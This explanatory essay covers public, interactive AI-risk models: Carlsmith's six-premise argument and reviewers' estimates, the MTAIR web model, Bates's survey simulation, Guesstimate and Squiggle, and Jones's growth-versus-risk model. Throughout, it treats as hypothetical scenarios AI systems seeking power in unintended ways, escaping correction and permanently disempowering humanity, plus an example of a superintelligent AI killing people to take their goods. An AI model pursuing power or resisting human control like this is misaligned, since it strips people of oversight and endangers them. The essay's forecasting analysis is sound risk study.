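# Interactive public models that let critics enter their own assumptions about AI risk

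## What is an interactive AI risk model, and what can a critic change in it?

An interactive AI risk model is a public calculation about the future of artificial intelligence that lets visitors change the inputs and see a new result. Some models estimate the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. Others estimate the year when AI will do nearly all AI research, or how fast the economy will grow once machines can do most jobs. The models are usually web pages with sliders, though some are spreadsheets or code. Their makers hope that people who disagree about AI will use them to find out exactly what they disagree about. However, each side may just enter numbers that produce the answer it started with.

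### A toy model

An AI risk model is a set of equations that turns assumptions into a result. In a made-up example, AI causes an existential catastrophe this century (human extinction, or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) only if three things happen: someone builds AI systems that can carry out long plans, one of those systems pursues a goal its makers did not intend, and people fail to stop it. The model multiplies three probabilities, one for each step.

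| | Default settings | Sceptic | Worried expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone builds such systems | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| One goes astray, if someone builds them | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| People fail to stop it, if one goes astray | 10% | 1% | 50% |
| **Catastrophe** | **4%** | **0.4%** | **27%** |

The first three rows hold the model's parameters, which are the numbers a user can change without changing the equations. The default settings are the values shown before the user changes anything. The second and third parameters are conditional probabilities, meaning that each gives the probability of one event if another has occurred. The 50% is the chance that an AI system goes astray this century if someone has built such systems. A user who reads it as the overall chance will count twice any doubt about whether such systems will be built.

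The chain of three steps is a structural assumption, a choice about which factors the model contains and how they connect, and the sliders can't change it. Another critic might think the reverse, that humanity survives only if three separate safeguards all hold, each with an 80% chance of holding. The probability of survival is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, which leaves a 49% chance of catastrophe. She could adjust the first model's sliders until it gave 49%, but she would not believe the numbers she had entered.

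A user who is unsure of an input can also enter a probability distribution, which spreads belief over a range of values. For example, instead of being fixed at 10%, the last step could be equally likely to have any value from 0% to 20%. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer then runs the model thousands of times, drawing a new value for the uncertain input each time. In the toy model, the results would range from 0% to 8%, with an average of 4%.

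A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view on the matter in dispute. Whether people can stop a runaway system is a crux for the sceptic, because accepting the worried expert's 50% for that last step would raise her total from 0.4% to 20%. Raising her 80% for whether anyone will build such a system to 100% would only raise the total to 0.5%, so that question is not a crux for her.

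### Three families

Some public models work just like the toy. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke the case for AI catastrophe into six steps and gave each a probability. Martin, Chrisman and Englander (2023), in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, put those steps on a web page with a slider for each. The output is a single probability of existential catastrophe, which a user can compare with the expert reviewers' figures.

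Simulations of takeoff and growth are much larger models. (Takeoff is the period in which AI moves from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it.) They calculate how investment buys computing power, how computing power and better algorithms let AI do more tasks, and how that automation speeds up further AI development. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* presents an interactive version of one such simulation, the Full Takeoff Model by Tom Davidson of the funder Open Philanthropy. Epoch AI, a research group, later built its own in *GATE* (2025), the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, which joins AI development to a standard model of a growing economy. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, offers a third. These simulations produce dates and growth rates, so anyone who wants a probability of catastrophe has to add further assumptions to get one.

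The third family of models uses linked questions instead of equations for the future. People who disagree choose the questions together, and each then forecasts the catastrophe twice per question, once supposing the answer is yes and once supposing it is no. This gives them a shared conditional structure, in which both sides accept the same questions but enter their own numbers. Organisers can then calculate how much each question matters to one person's forecast and to the gap between two people's forecasts. In the summer of 2022, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that found large disagreements between domain experts and generalist forecasters about threats to humanity. They followed it in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents agree on questions and work through them together. The participants were 22 generalist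 forecasters and domain experts who disagreed about AI.

### How far in a critic can get

Moving a slider is the most limited way to change a model. It lets a critic who accepts the model's steps change a number she thinks is wrong, which is enough for many disputes. It also lets people see what follows from assumptions they don't hold. Epoch AI tells users of the GATE playground to read every output as a forecast that holds if the settings and equations do, not as Epoch's own prediction. A critic who dislikes the default result therefore has to say which setting she would change, because her dislike doesn't show that the modellers made an error.

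Sceptics often want to express uncertainty about a parameter rather than lower it, and for that they need to replace the single number with a distribution. In the published code of Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*, users give each parameter an aggressive, a best-guess and a conservative value, which the program treats as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of a distribution, respectively. Epoch's own Monte Carlo analysis drew 10,000 samples. Users can also set how strongly the parameters are correlated, which matters to anyone who thinks that an error in one input makes an error in another more likely. Two people with the same best guesses can disagree about the ranges and correlations, and a page with only single-value sliders would not show that disagreement.

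Some models let users switch a whole mechanism on or off, so critics can express a disagreement about causes. GATE has a switch that makes investors unsure how much computing power automation will take and lets them learn as they go. Another switch makes them undervalue research whose benefits go partly to others. But users can choose only from the options the builders included. GATE lets them assume either that workers who lose their tasks to AI move smoothly to the remaining tasks or that they leave the labour force for good. Neither option fits the view of an economist who expects ten years of painful retraining.

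Her objection is structural, and the GATE paper acknowledges this kind of limitation. It separates uncertainty about parameter values from structural simplifications, and warns that trying a range of values cannot fully address the simplifications. Some of what GATE omits cannot be added with any combination of sliders. The model has no term for a shortage of training data, which the paper says could make its automation dates too early. It also leaves out technological progress unrelated to AI, including any help that AI might give to research in general, which could make its growth figures too low.

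A critic with that sort of complaint can copy the code and rewrite it, if the code is public and she can program. Anyone may download the Full Takeoff Model, change an equation and rerun it, although the project's front page carries the notice "I don't recommend looking at the code right now". Rewriting the code can express almost any disagreement about how things work, but it takes days, whereas moving a slider takes seconds. Few sceptics of AI risk will spend days working on a model whose premise they doubt.

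The last option is to build a rival model. Thomas Kwa did so in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a note from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. Kwa found the AI Futures Project's 33-parameter model hard to understand and far too sensitive to one parameter, which governs whether AI's time horizon (the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate) grows ever faster. He said that changing this parameter could move the date when AI fully automates coding from 2028 to 2049. His replacement has eight parameters and took about 15 hours. It leaves out time horizons and the separate treatment of "research taste" (the skill of choosing which experiments to run), and it never lets AI automate 100% of the research.

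Kwa published a list of every assumption he had changed, so readers can see the disagreement item by item. His median date for 99% automation of AI research was in 2032, and he concluded that the bigger model's conclusions were fairly robust to simplification. This suggests that much of the argument about its extra components matters little for the date. The result is weaker evidence about what happens afterwards, because Kwa left takeoff out of scope and the two models share much of their economics.

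None of these options helps much when people mean different things by the same words. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, sorts the premises behind disputes about AI risk into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Parameters suit the factual premises, and switches, rewrites and rivals suit the causal ones. But if one user counts a permanent dictatorship as an existential catastrophe and another does not, the same slider stands for two different things, and neither user can see this on the screen. Moral premises play only a small part, as in GATE's discount rate, which sets how much less future consumption counts than present consumption.

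### Cowen's complaint

In April 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen looked for a refereed paper with a formal model showing that the risk from advanced AI was high. In *This GPT-4 answer speaks for itself* (2023), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, he reports that he asked the chatbot GPT-4 and got an answer not far from "there is no such paper". He had also asked people who ought to know, and one replied "zero". Cowen allowed that the risk might still be high, but he argued that if the chance of disaster were 99%, 80%, or even 30%, somebody should be able to model its basic mechanics.

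The following month, Cowen (2023) linked in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* to an EconTalk conversation in which he made this point more bluntly. He said that in about twenty years of serious discussion, "there isn't a single model done". He compared AI with COVID and climate change, where a doubter can look at many models, decide whether to like them and see them tested against data. The forum post *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* quotes him at length.

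Taken literally, the complaint was wrong, because Carlsmith's six probabilities were already public. One reader of the forum post pointed to them but doubted that Cowen would like them. Another had built a small simulation and sent it to Cowen, who, by that reader's account, agreed that it was cool but not actual evidence. A third thought the demand was misguided because so little is known about how the technology will develop that any mathematics would be a "pretense of knowledge".

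In the discussion of Martin and colleagues' post that August, the modellers replied that a fair model would use equations for technical questions and other methods for the rest. Explicit models can address when AI systems of a given ability will arrive, but judging whether a misaligned system, once deployed, could do enormous damage requires risk assessment with experts. Governments use wargames and specialists to assess the chance of a war between the United States and China over Taiwan, and nobody demands an equation for it. Even the COVID models that Cowen admired combined a mathematical account of infection with much rougher guesses about how the public would behave.

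This division of labour is reasonable, but it concedes more to Cowen than it seems to. In the toy model, the sceptic and the worried expert differ greatly only on the last step, whether people could stop a system that had gone astray, which is the kind of step the reply leaves to judgement. One participant in the same discussion objected that economists distinguish a model from a survey of experts, and that Cowen had asked for a model. Cowen presumably wanted an account of the incentives of AI companies, regulators and the AI systems themselves. GATE, whose documentation thanks Cowen among others for feedback, has the equations and the economics he called for, but it models growth rather than catastrophe.

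Like Cowen, Martin and colleagues had a reason to want models, which they saw as a cure for polarisation. Their precedent was a dispute over old oil platforms off Santa Barbara, on which 22 organisations, including oil companies, environmental groups and fishermen, had disagreed for decades. By the modellers' account, using a shared model turned the discussion towards specific assumptions and options, 20 of the 22 backed the same plan, and California wrote it into law. The result is encouraging, but the account comes from advocates of the method. Those organisations also had a decision to make together and a list of options to choose from, whereas opponents on AI risk are usually arguing about the probability of something that has never happened.

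### Two hypotheses

*A Basic Economics-Style Model of AI Existential Risk*, a later answer to Cowen, starts with a textbook economy of traders and gives one of them, a superintelligent AI, the option of killing the others and taking their goods. No other choice ever leaves the AI better off. The author expresses both of the expectations that people bring to these tools. The author first thought that such models have enough degrees of freedom to produce any conclusion, and admits that this one feels "almost like cheating", but defends it as a way to press doubters to clarify where they disagree. They might think that AI could not kill everyone, or that its makers would give it safer goals. One commenter quickly raised another possibility, that living humans might produce things the AI wants.

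The first hypothesis is that interactive models help people locate cruxes. The second is that they let each side confirm its priors, the beliefs it held before opening the model. We can't tell which is right from the final probabilities alone. In the table above, the totals of 0.4% and 27% come from a disagreement about one step. A second sceptic who enters 16% for every step and a worried expert who enters 65% for every step would also get about 0.4% and 27%. If the first sceptic adopts her opponent's number for the last step, her total rises to 20%. If the second sceptic adopts any one of his opponent's numbers, his total rises only to 1.7%. He and his opponent seem to differ in general outlook, and that difference is spread evenly over the three sliders.

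If the tools locate cruxes, opponents should differ mainly on a few parameters or structural choices, and swapping those should remove most of the difference between their results. When asked, opponents should agree that these are what divide them. Some users should get results that surprise them, and either change their overall view or identify an input they now think was wrong. Modellers should sometimes revise a model in response to criticism, even when the revision moves the headline result in a direction they had not argued for.

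If the second hypothesis is right, users' totals will match what they believed beforehand, and their inputs will all lean the same way. Users who dislike a result will adjust the inputs until it changes, or override it with their own judgement without saying which part of the model is wrong. Objections to a model's structure will come mainly from people whose views conflict with its output.

If critics mostly change the same parameter, that is weaker evidence than it looks that they have found the source of their disagreement, because a sceptic can decide on a total of 0.4% and lower the last slider until the model produces it. A better check is to ask what she would have to learn to raise her 1% on that slider, and whether she would then accept the new total. It also helps to have a record of her overall probability from before she opened the model. Two people can agree on where their main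 disagreement lies and still keep their original numbers, perhaps because nothing either could learn this year would settle it. A failure to converge is therefore evidence against the claim that these tools change minds, but much weaker evidence against the claim that they locate disagreements.

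## What happens when people put their own numbers into an argument for AI catastrophe?

Joe Carlsmith's six-step argument is a good place to see what these tools do, because a dozen reviewers, a panel of forecasters and 42 survey respondents have put numbers into it or a close variant. Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy, gave probabilities partly so that people could disagree with him more precisely. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) considers one kind of catastrophe, in which AI systems permanently take power from people by 2070. These systems beat the best humans at something that brings real power, such as science or hacking, make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over people would do for them.

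His premises are below, each with a probability that is conditional on the earlier ones.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
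5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. Carlsmith defines an "existential catastrophe" as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically reach, so people might survive one. He tells readers they can substitute their own definition.

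He did not put much weight on the 5%. When he entered low and high guesses for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised the total to over 10%. His note gives only the new total, so readers can't tell which premises' probabilities he had changed.

### Twelve reviewers and a panel of forecasters

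Open Philanthropy asked people to review a draft and enter their own numbers. Carlsmith collected twelve of the results in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), which he kept adding to until October 2023. The highest total, over 77%, came from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group long worried about AI. The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest, 0.00002%, which is almost four million times smaller. Six of the twelve gave 2% or less, and three gave 30% or more.

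The last reviews Carlsmith added came from superforecasters, generalists selected for their excellent records on short-range forecasting questions. The forecasting company Good Judgment had them answer alone first and then challenge one another on a shared platform. Their final combined estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe was 1%.

| | 1. Can build | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment hard | 4. Major damage | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Stated total |
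|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | no answer | 2% |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
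| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |

The reviewers differed most on the third premise, the difficulty of alignment, and on the fifth, whether the damage would grow into the disempowerment of humanity. They differed much less on the incentives premise, which ten of the eleven who answered it put between 50% and 90%. Thorstad accounts for much of the spread. If he took Carlsmith's numbers for the third and fifth premises and kept his own for the other four, his total would rise from 0.00002% to 0.7%. Without him, the first and fourth premises look about as contested as the third and fifth, so no single premise explains why the whole group disagreed.

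Some individual disagreements are easy to trace to particular premises, though. The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer both gave 2%. Wallace doubted that anyone could build the systems by 2070, and his total would be 11% with Carlsmith's 65% for that premise. The engineer thought that people would probably build them and would find them hard to align, but expected early failures to prompt corrections before any failure caused a trillion dollars of damage. With Carlsmith's number for the fourth premise, the engineer's total would be 15%, three times Carlsmith's own. Leopold Aschenbrenner, later a researcher at OpenAI, gave the same numbers as Carlsmith on three premises, so their tenfold disagreement comes entirely from the other three.

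Other pairs' disagreements seem to reflect more general differences in outlook. Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, gave all six premises lower probabilities than the forecaster Eli Lifland did. They differed most on alignment, but if Garfinkel had accepted Lifland's 75% there, his overall estimate would have risen only from 0.4% to 2%, still far below Lifland's 30%.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked with Lifland at the AI Futures Project, didn't accept the 44% that his six numbers multiply to, and gave 65% instead. He and Soares both worried that multiplying many steps biases the answer downwards. Soares also regrouped the premises, giving a 95% chance that alignment is hard and 95% for everything that follows.

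The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much less worried about the last three. Combining their numbers for the first three with his for the last three would give a 10% chance of catastrophe. They expected people to build dangerous systems and find them hard to align, but also to stop the resulting trouble. Part of the difference was moral, since they gave only a 40% chance that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, while he gave 95%. Carlsmith replied that he was less inclined to defer to forecasters on what was largely a question of ethics. Their result made him somewhat more sceptical of his own view, but he said that their written arguments hadn't moved him much.

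### Drawing the numbers

A web app from 2023 turns a user's six numbers into a flow diagram. All the possible futures start as one wide stream, and at each premise the futures in which it fails branch off. With Carlsmith's numbers, 35 of every 100 futures branch off at the first premise, 13 at the second and 31 at the third, and about five reach the end. With Wallace's numbers, 90 of every 100 would branch off at the first premise. With the engineer's numbers, the stream would stay fairly wide until the fourth premise, where 32 of the remaining 36 would branch off.

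The picture helps users avoid a common mistake about conditional probabilities by showing that each number applies only to the futures that are left. It also shows how two people with the same total differ. But six single numbers can't show how unsure the user is about any of them, and a stream with one channel can't show a catastrophe that happens another way.

Martin and colleagues tried to represent both kinds of doubt in a web model. They hoped a model could do for AI risk what an earlier one had done for the Santa Barbara oil platforms. Theirs is part of the Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project and runs on Analytica, a program for building models as diagrams. It has about 150 parts, but the opening page shows little more than the six sliders. When the user moves a slider, the page recalculates, for each premise, the chance that it and all the earlier ones are true.

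The model behind the sliders is an influence diagram, in which each box stands for a quantity and each arrow means that one quantity affects another. Clicking a box shows its definition, so a critic can check how the model arrives at a result without reading code. Dashed arrows mark considerations that the user should think about before choosing a number, but that the program doesn't use in its calculations.

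From a menu, the user can then run the model with the answers of any of Carlsmith's reviewers, or of several at once, alongside their own. The modellers reported a median of 9.15% among the reviewers, although most of the reviewers had given totals of 3.5% or less. This is probably because the model took the middle answer to each premise separately and multiplied those answers together. The result is a composite that may not match any actual reviewer's view.

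The model also takes the reviewers' disagreement as an input. For each premise, it fits a probability distribution to their answers. The 40% on Carlsmith's third slider is the probability that alignment is hard, whereas the distribution gives the chance that a randomly chosen expert would answer 20%, 40% or 80%. The modellers call this "meta-uncertainty". They used a bell curve on the logarithm of the odds, which keeps every answer between 0% and 100%, and matched its width to the spread of the reviewers' answers. A Monte Carlo simulation then repeatedly drew an answer for each premise and multiplied them. Half of the simulated experts had totals below 1%, and only a tenth had totals above 15%.

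Those simulated experts give lower estimates of the risk than the real ones, about a quarter of whom gave 30% or more. The model draws the answer to each premise independently, as if a person's view on alignment were unrelated to her view on disempowerment. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Soares gave high answers to almost every premise, and a simulation that mixes different people's answers will rarely produce a set like theirs.

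The last step weighs the whole argument against outside priors, which are expectations that come from broad comparisons and not from the argument's details. The modellers offer five such comparisons:

- what happens when a more capable species appears
- how reliable past arguments about human extinction have been
- how likely any given century is to be the most important one
- how well futurists have done
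- how often people have overrated a new technology

The user decides how much risk these considerations imply and how much weight to give the six-premise argument relative to them. If the argument implies a 5% risk and the considerations imply 1%, a simple weighted average is 4% when the argument counts three times as much, and 3% when they count equally.

This feature suits sceptics who can't name a false premise but distrust long arguments about unprecedented events. Martin and colleagues thought many superforecasters were sceptics of this kind. It also lets any user lower or raise the total without saying what is wrong with the argument, so readers learn less about a disagreement from a change in the weights than from a change in one of the six sliders.

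### What users wanted to change

One of the modellers took the model to a workshop with fellows of PIBBSS, a programme that brings researchers from other fields into AI safety. Most of the fellows' complaints were about the model's structure.

The participants suggested splitting the third premise to ask separately how likely someone is to build a misaligned system and how hard it is to build an aligned one. They took the premise to mean that alignment is hard enough for at least one misaligned system to exist somewhere. Even then, a careful company might have well-behaved systems and use them to defend against a reckless competitor's. Anyone answering the fourth premise therefore has to estimate the damage with and without such defenders and average the results.

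They also found "advanced capabilities" too vague, and wanted measurable skills such as hacking, economic manipulation and spreading propaganda. The order in which AI systems acquire these abilities could change the risk. A system that understands its situation before it can plan well might try some clumsy manipulation and get caught, giving people a useful warning. One with a single dangerous skill but little understanding might still design and release a biological weapon. The trillion-dollar threshold was also a problem, because an AI system could gain power quietly and legally without doing that much damage, and nobody was sure whether the cost of defences should count towards it.

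Finally, the participants asked for equal weight on the argument and the outside priors, which would give the priors more weight than the default settings did. They pointed out that financial markets did not seem to expect AI to transform the economy soon, and that few outsiders had examined the arguments about alignment closely. This change lowers the result if a user's priors are lower than the argument's total. But the same participants also thought that Carlsmith's structure was biased towards optimism, so they don't seem to have chosen their objections to reach a number they wanted. However, they had already chosen to work on AI safety, and economists might have raised different objections.

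They also complained that the model leaves out disasters in which no AI system seeks power. The forecaster Peter Wildeford used a method that can include these. According to AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*, he assigned probabilities to thirteen ways this century could go, and the five in which AI leads to existential catastrophe added up to about 25%. Rogue AI systems accounted for 14 percentage points, and the other 11 came from people using AI to take over the world and from the abuse of animals or digital minds. Carlsmith's sliders don't cover those 11 points, so comparing Wildeford's 25% with Carlsmith's figure would overstate how much the two men disagree about rogue AI.

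### Replacing each number with a distribution

Alex Bates, a health economist, kept Carlsmith's chain of premises almost intact but changed the inputs. Bates wrote *'Dissolving' AI Risk* for a contest in which the Future Fund, a philanthropic body, invited people to change its mind about AI. Open Philanthropy later named Bates among the winners of its own 2023 contest.

The Future Fund had asked about the risk once somebody invents artificial general intelligence (AGI), so Bates dropped the premise about when that would happen. Bates replaced it with the premise that nobody deliberately orders the AGI to do something catastrophic, then surveyed 42 readers of blogs and forums that often discuss AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. Multiplying their average answers gave a probability of 18.7%. When Bates asked for the overall probability directly, the average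 was 23.2%.

Bates then kept the answers separate instead of averaging them first. A computer picked one respondent's answer to each premise at random, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the runs gave a risk below 3%, and about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. Bates summarised the results with a geometric mean of 1.6%, less than a tenth of the figure from multiplying the averages.

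The runs cluster at the low end because the answers are multiplied together, so one low answer makes the product small and high answers can't raise it again. For example, four answers of 60% followed by one of 10% give about 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% leaves that result unchanged.

Two premises are enough to show why the choice of average matters so much. Suppose that three experts answer 10%, 50% and 90% to the first premise, three others give the same answers to the second, and nobody knows whom to believe. There are nine equally likely combinations:

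| | Second premise 10% | Second premise 50% | Second premise 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First premise 10%** | 1% | 5% | 9% |
| **First premise 50%** | 5% | 25% | 45% |
| **First premise 90%** | 9% | 45% | 81% |

The same beliefs give different probabilities depending on how the nine results are summarized. Their mean is 25%, the same as the product of the two middle answers. Their median, the result with as many above it as below it, is 9%. For the geometric mean, Bates converted each probability into odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Multiplying the nine odds, taking the ninth root and converting the answer back into a probability gives about 16%. In Bates's simulation, the mean was 9.65%, and the geometric mean was lower than both the mean and the median.

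Only the mean gives the probability of catastrophe in this example. If there were 900 worlds, a hundred for each cell of the table, catastrophe would happen in one of the first hundred, five of the next, and so on up to 81 of the last, for a total of 225, or 25%. The median is the risk in the world in the middle when they are ranked by risk.

### The dispute over 1.6%

Readers of the essay saw this quickly. One imagined a bet that pays 80 dollars if you win and costs 20 if you lose, where your chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. Your overall chance is 25%, so the bet is worth taking. The geometric mean of the odds gives a chance of only about 9%, and anyone who relied on it would turn the bet down. Another reader pointed out that in Bates's own results, 7.6% of the simulated worlds have a risk above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute more than 2.6 percentage points to the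 overall probability, so it can't be 1.6%.

Martin and colleagues reached a similar verdict with their Analytica model. When they started from Carlsmith's premises and added more and more uncertainty, the median result fell from 5% to about 0.75%, but the mean hardly moved. For two independent uncertain quantities x and y, the mean of the product is the product of the means:

E[xy] = E[x] × E[y]

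If the probabilities of two premises, x and y, vary independently, the mean of their product equals the product of their means. Uncertainty about them therefore doesn't lower the estimated risk, as long as each mean stays the same. If x and y tend to rise and fall together, the mean of their product is higher.

Bates had borrowed the method from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who applied it to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that we see no aliens although many estimates imply there should be plenty. The method works for that problem because they wanted to know the chance that the galaxy contains no other civilisation we could detect, and uncertain inputs raise that chance by making very small results more common. For AI, the relevant figure is the average risk across all the runs, and in an average the many small results don't cancel the few large ones.

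Bates replied that no single summary was clearly right for this purpose, and that the geometric mean of odds is a respectable way to pool forecasts from different people. It is, but pooling forecasts is a different task from working out one's own probability after seeing them, and the Future Fund wanted fair betting odds. Bates agreed that the choice of average would determine whether the essay should move the Fund's estimate. By Bates's own account, nearly all the respondents put the total above 1.6%. When pressed on this, Bates said that most of them were wrong because they had given single numbers and ignored the uncertainty around them. That seems unfair to the respondents, since a person who says 60% has normally taken her doubts into account already.

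Other objections concerned the data. Bates admits in the essay that the method is "incredibly brittle" if answers to different premises are correlated. At a reader's request, Bates multiplied each respondent's own six answers before averaging, which raised the geometric mean from 1.6% to about 2.3%, though gaps in the survey data may explain part of the change. Removing the lowest tenth of the answers from the simulation had a larger effect, raising the geometric mean to around 7%. A reader had suggested this test, and Bates called the sensitivity to extreme answers an important limitation that the essay had overlooked. When readers objected that the model's structure itself produced low numbers, Bates answered that they should publish a rival model.

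Bates's best defence, which does not depend on any average, is his argument that funders should spend more on learning whether the risk from AI is high or low. Suppose, by analogy, that you buy a house in a street where a bad electrician wired some of the homes. Those homes each have a 50% chance of fire each year, and the others have a 1% chance. You could insure against the average risk, but it would be better to find out who wired your house, because you would sell a dangerous one and hardly worry about a safe one.

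The analogy holds only if the simulated worlds correspond to real possibilities, and a survey of opinions can't guarantee that. One respondent might say 50% because she thinks our survival depends on something like a coin flip in 2040. Another might say 50% because he thinks alignment is either very easy or nearly impossible but doesn't know which. The survey records the same answer for both, although research could settle only the second person's question.

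These objections don't apply to a more modest result from Bates's survey, because it only compares the answers of two groups. The self-described experts put the chance that a misbehaving AGI would go on to disempower humanity at 76%, while the average over all respondents was 57%. According to Bates, this premise was the only major difference between experts and non-experts, and it accounted for almost all of the gap between their totals. The superforecasters' answer was also proportionally furthest below Carlsmith's on this premise.

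## How do Guesstimate and Squiggle let critics rewrite a model?

Bates told readers who disliked the structure of his model to publish a rival, which takes a lot of work. Guesstimate and Squiggle reduce that work. Guesstimate is an online spreadsheet whose cells can hold ranges as well as numbers, and Squiggle is a small programming language for the same kind of estimate. The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), which Ozzie Gooen started in 2019, runs both. Gooen (2015) announced the spreadsheet in *Guesstimate*, complaining that people who wanted to calculate with uncertain numbers mostly had to choose between expensive Excel plug-ins and statistical programming packages.

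### From a range to a result

Guesstimate's documentation has an example about piano tuners in Boston. A user who thinks the city has between 85,000 and 150,000 pianos types "85000 to 150000" into a cell. The program treats the two numbers as the 5th and 95th percentiles, which leaves a 5% chance of fewer pianos and a 5% chance of more.

Squiggle uses the same notation. Two percentiles don't determine the shape of a distribution, so Squiggle uses a lognormal distribution for positive numbers. This is a bell curve on the logarithm of the quantity, with a long tail of high values. The range "1 to 10" therefore has a median of 3.2 and a mean of 4.0, both below the midpoint of 5.5.

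This default can cause errors when a critic enters a probability. If she writes "0.5 to 0.9" for the chance that alignment is hard, about one sample in eighty will be above 100%. Both tools also offer the beta distribution, which is safer because it stays between 0 and 1.

The tools then run a Monte Carlo simulation. Guesstimate draws 5,000 samples for each uncertain expression, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. To multiply two cells, it multiplies the first sample from each, then the second from each, and so on, and the 5,000 products form the new distribution. Squiggle Hub, the website where people write and share Squiggle code, draws 1,000 samples by default, so an outcome with a one-in-a-thousand chance may not appear.

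Formulas that use the same quantity twice need more care. The documentation for squiggle.c, a version of Squiggle in the language C, gives an example in which *a* is 1 to 10, *b* is 2 × *a* and *c* is *b* ÷ *a*. If the program reuses the same draws of *a*, *c* is always 2. If it draws *a* afresh the second time, *c* varies widely, and the documentation says users can't tell from the code which they will get. A critic might think that the difficulty of alignment affects both whether an AI system goes astray and whether people can stop it. Fresh draws would treat the two steps as independent, the same weakness readers found in Bates's simulation. A Python version of the language, squigglepy, has a command for correlating variables.

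Both tools make it easy to change another person's model. Anyone can edit the cells of a public Guesstimate model, but the site saves only the owner's changes. On Squiggle Hub, a critic can copy a model's code into her own model and edit any line, including the equations. *Announcing Squiggle Hub* also promised a way for one model to import another's code, so that users could build on estimates they trusted and receive later revisions automatically.

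### Deploy or hold off, in nine lines

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has a model of AI risk that is short enough to rewrite in full. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers an AI that would raise growth in consumption per person from 2% to 10% a year but might kill everyone when society first deploys it. Deploying is worth it if

welfare without AI < (1 − risk) × welfare with AI.

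The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 minus the ratio of welfare without AI to welfare with it. That ratio depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, which economists call the curvature of utility. At a curvature of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, while at 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

In Squiggle, the model looks like this:

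```
risk = 0.10        // chance that deploying AI kills everyone
curvature = 1.01   // how fast extra consumption loses its value
lifeYear = 6       // value of a year of life, in years of consumption
discount = 0.02    // time preference less births (1%), plus deaths (1%)
k = curvature - 1
ceiling = lifeYear + 1 / k
welfare(growth) = ceiling / discount - 1 / (k * (discount + k * growth))
cutoff = 1 - welfare(0.02) / welfare(0.10)
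deploy = risk < cutoff
```

The 10% risk is only an illustration, and the other inputs are Jones's. He gets the 6 by dividing $250,000, a typical American value for a year of life, by consumption of about $40,000 per person. The curvature is 1.01 because the formula would divide by zero at 1. The `ceiling` is the most welfare a person could get from a year of life, however rich she became.

A critic who thinks AI is twice as dangerous as the model assumes can edit the first line, and one who accepts the 10% but thinks wealth matters less can edit the second.

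| | Risk | Curvature | Highest acceptable risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 10% | 1.01 | 35% | Deploy |
| First critic | 20% | 1.01 | 35% | Deploy |
| Second critic | 10% | 2 | 4.9% | Hold off |

Only the second critic reverses the conclusion. At a curvature of 2, an average American gets 6 units of welfare a year and could never get more than 7. Total future welfare, after discounting, is 325 without AI and about 342 with it, a gain too small to justify a 10% chance of losing everything. Jones calculates that even an AI that instantly made everyone infinitely rich would justify a risk of only about 7%.

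Curvature looks like the crux here, but it was not in the simpler model that opens Jones's paper. There, society chooses how many years to run the AI, and each year brings 10% growth and a further risk of extinction. With a curvature of 1 and a risk of 1% a year, the best plan is to run it for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. At 2% a year, the best plan is never to start. A year's growth is worth 10% of consumption, while each percentage point of risk is as bad as losing 6% of consumption, so a year's risk amounts to a 6% loss in the first case and 12% in the second. Doubling the risk changes nothing in the nine-line model, because there society takes the risk once and keeps the faster growth for good. Two people therefore need to agree on whether the risk comes once or every year before they can tell which number to argue about.

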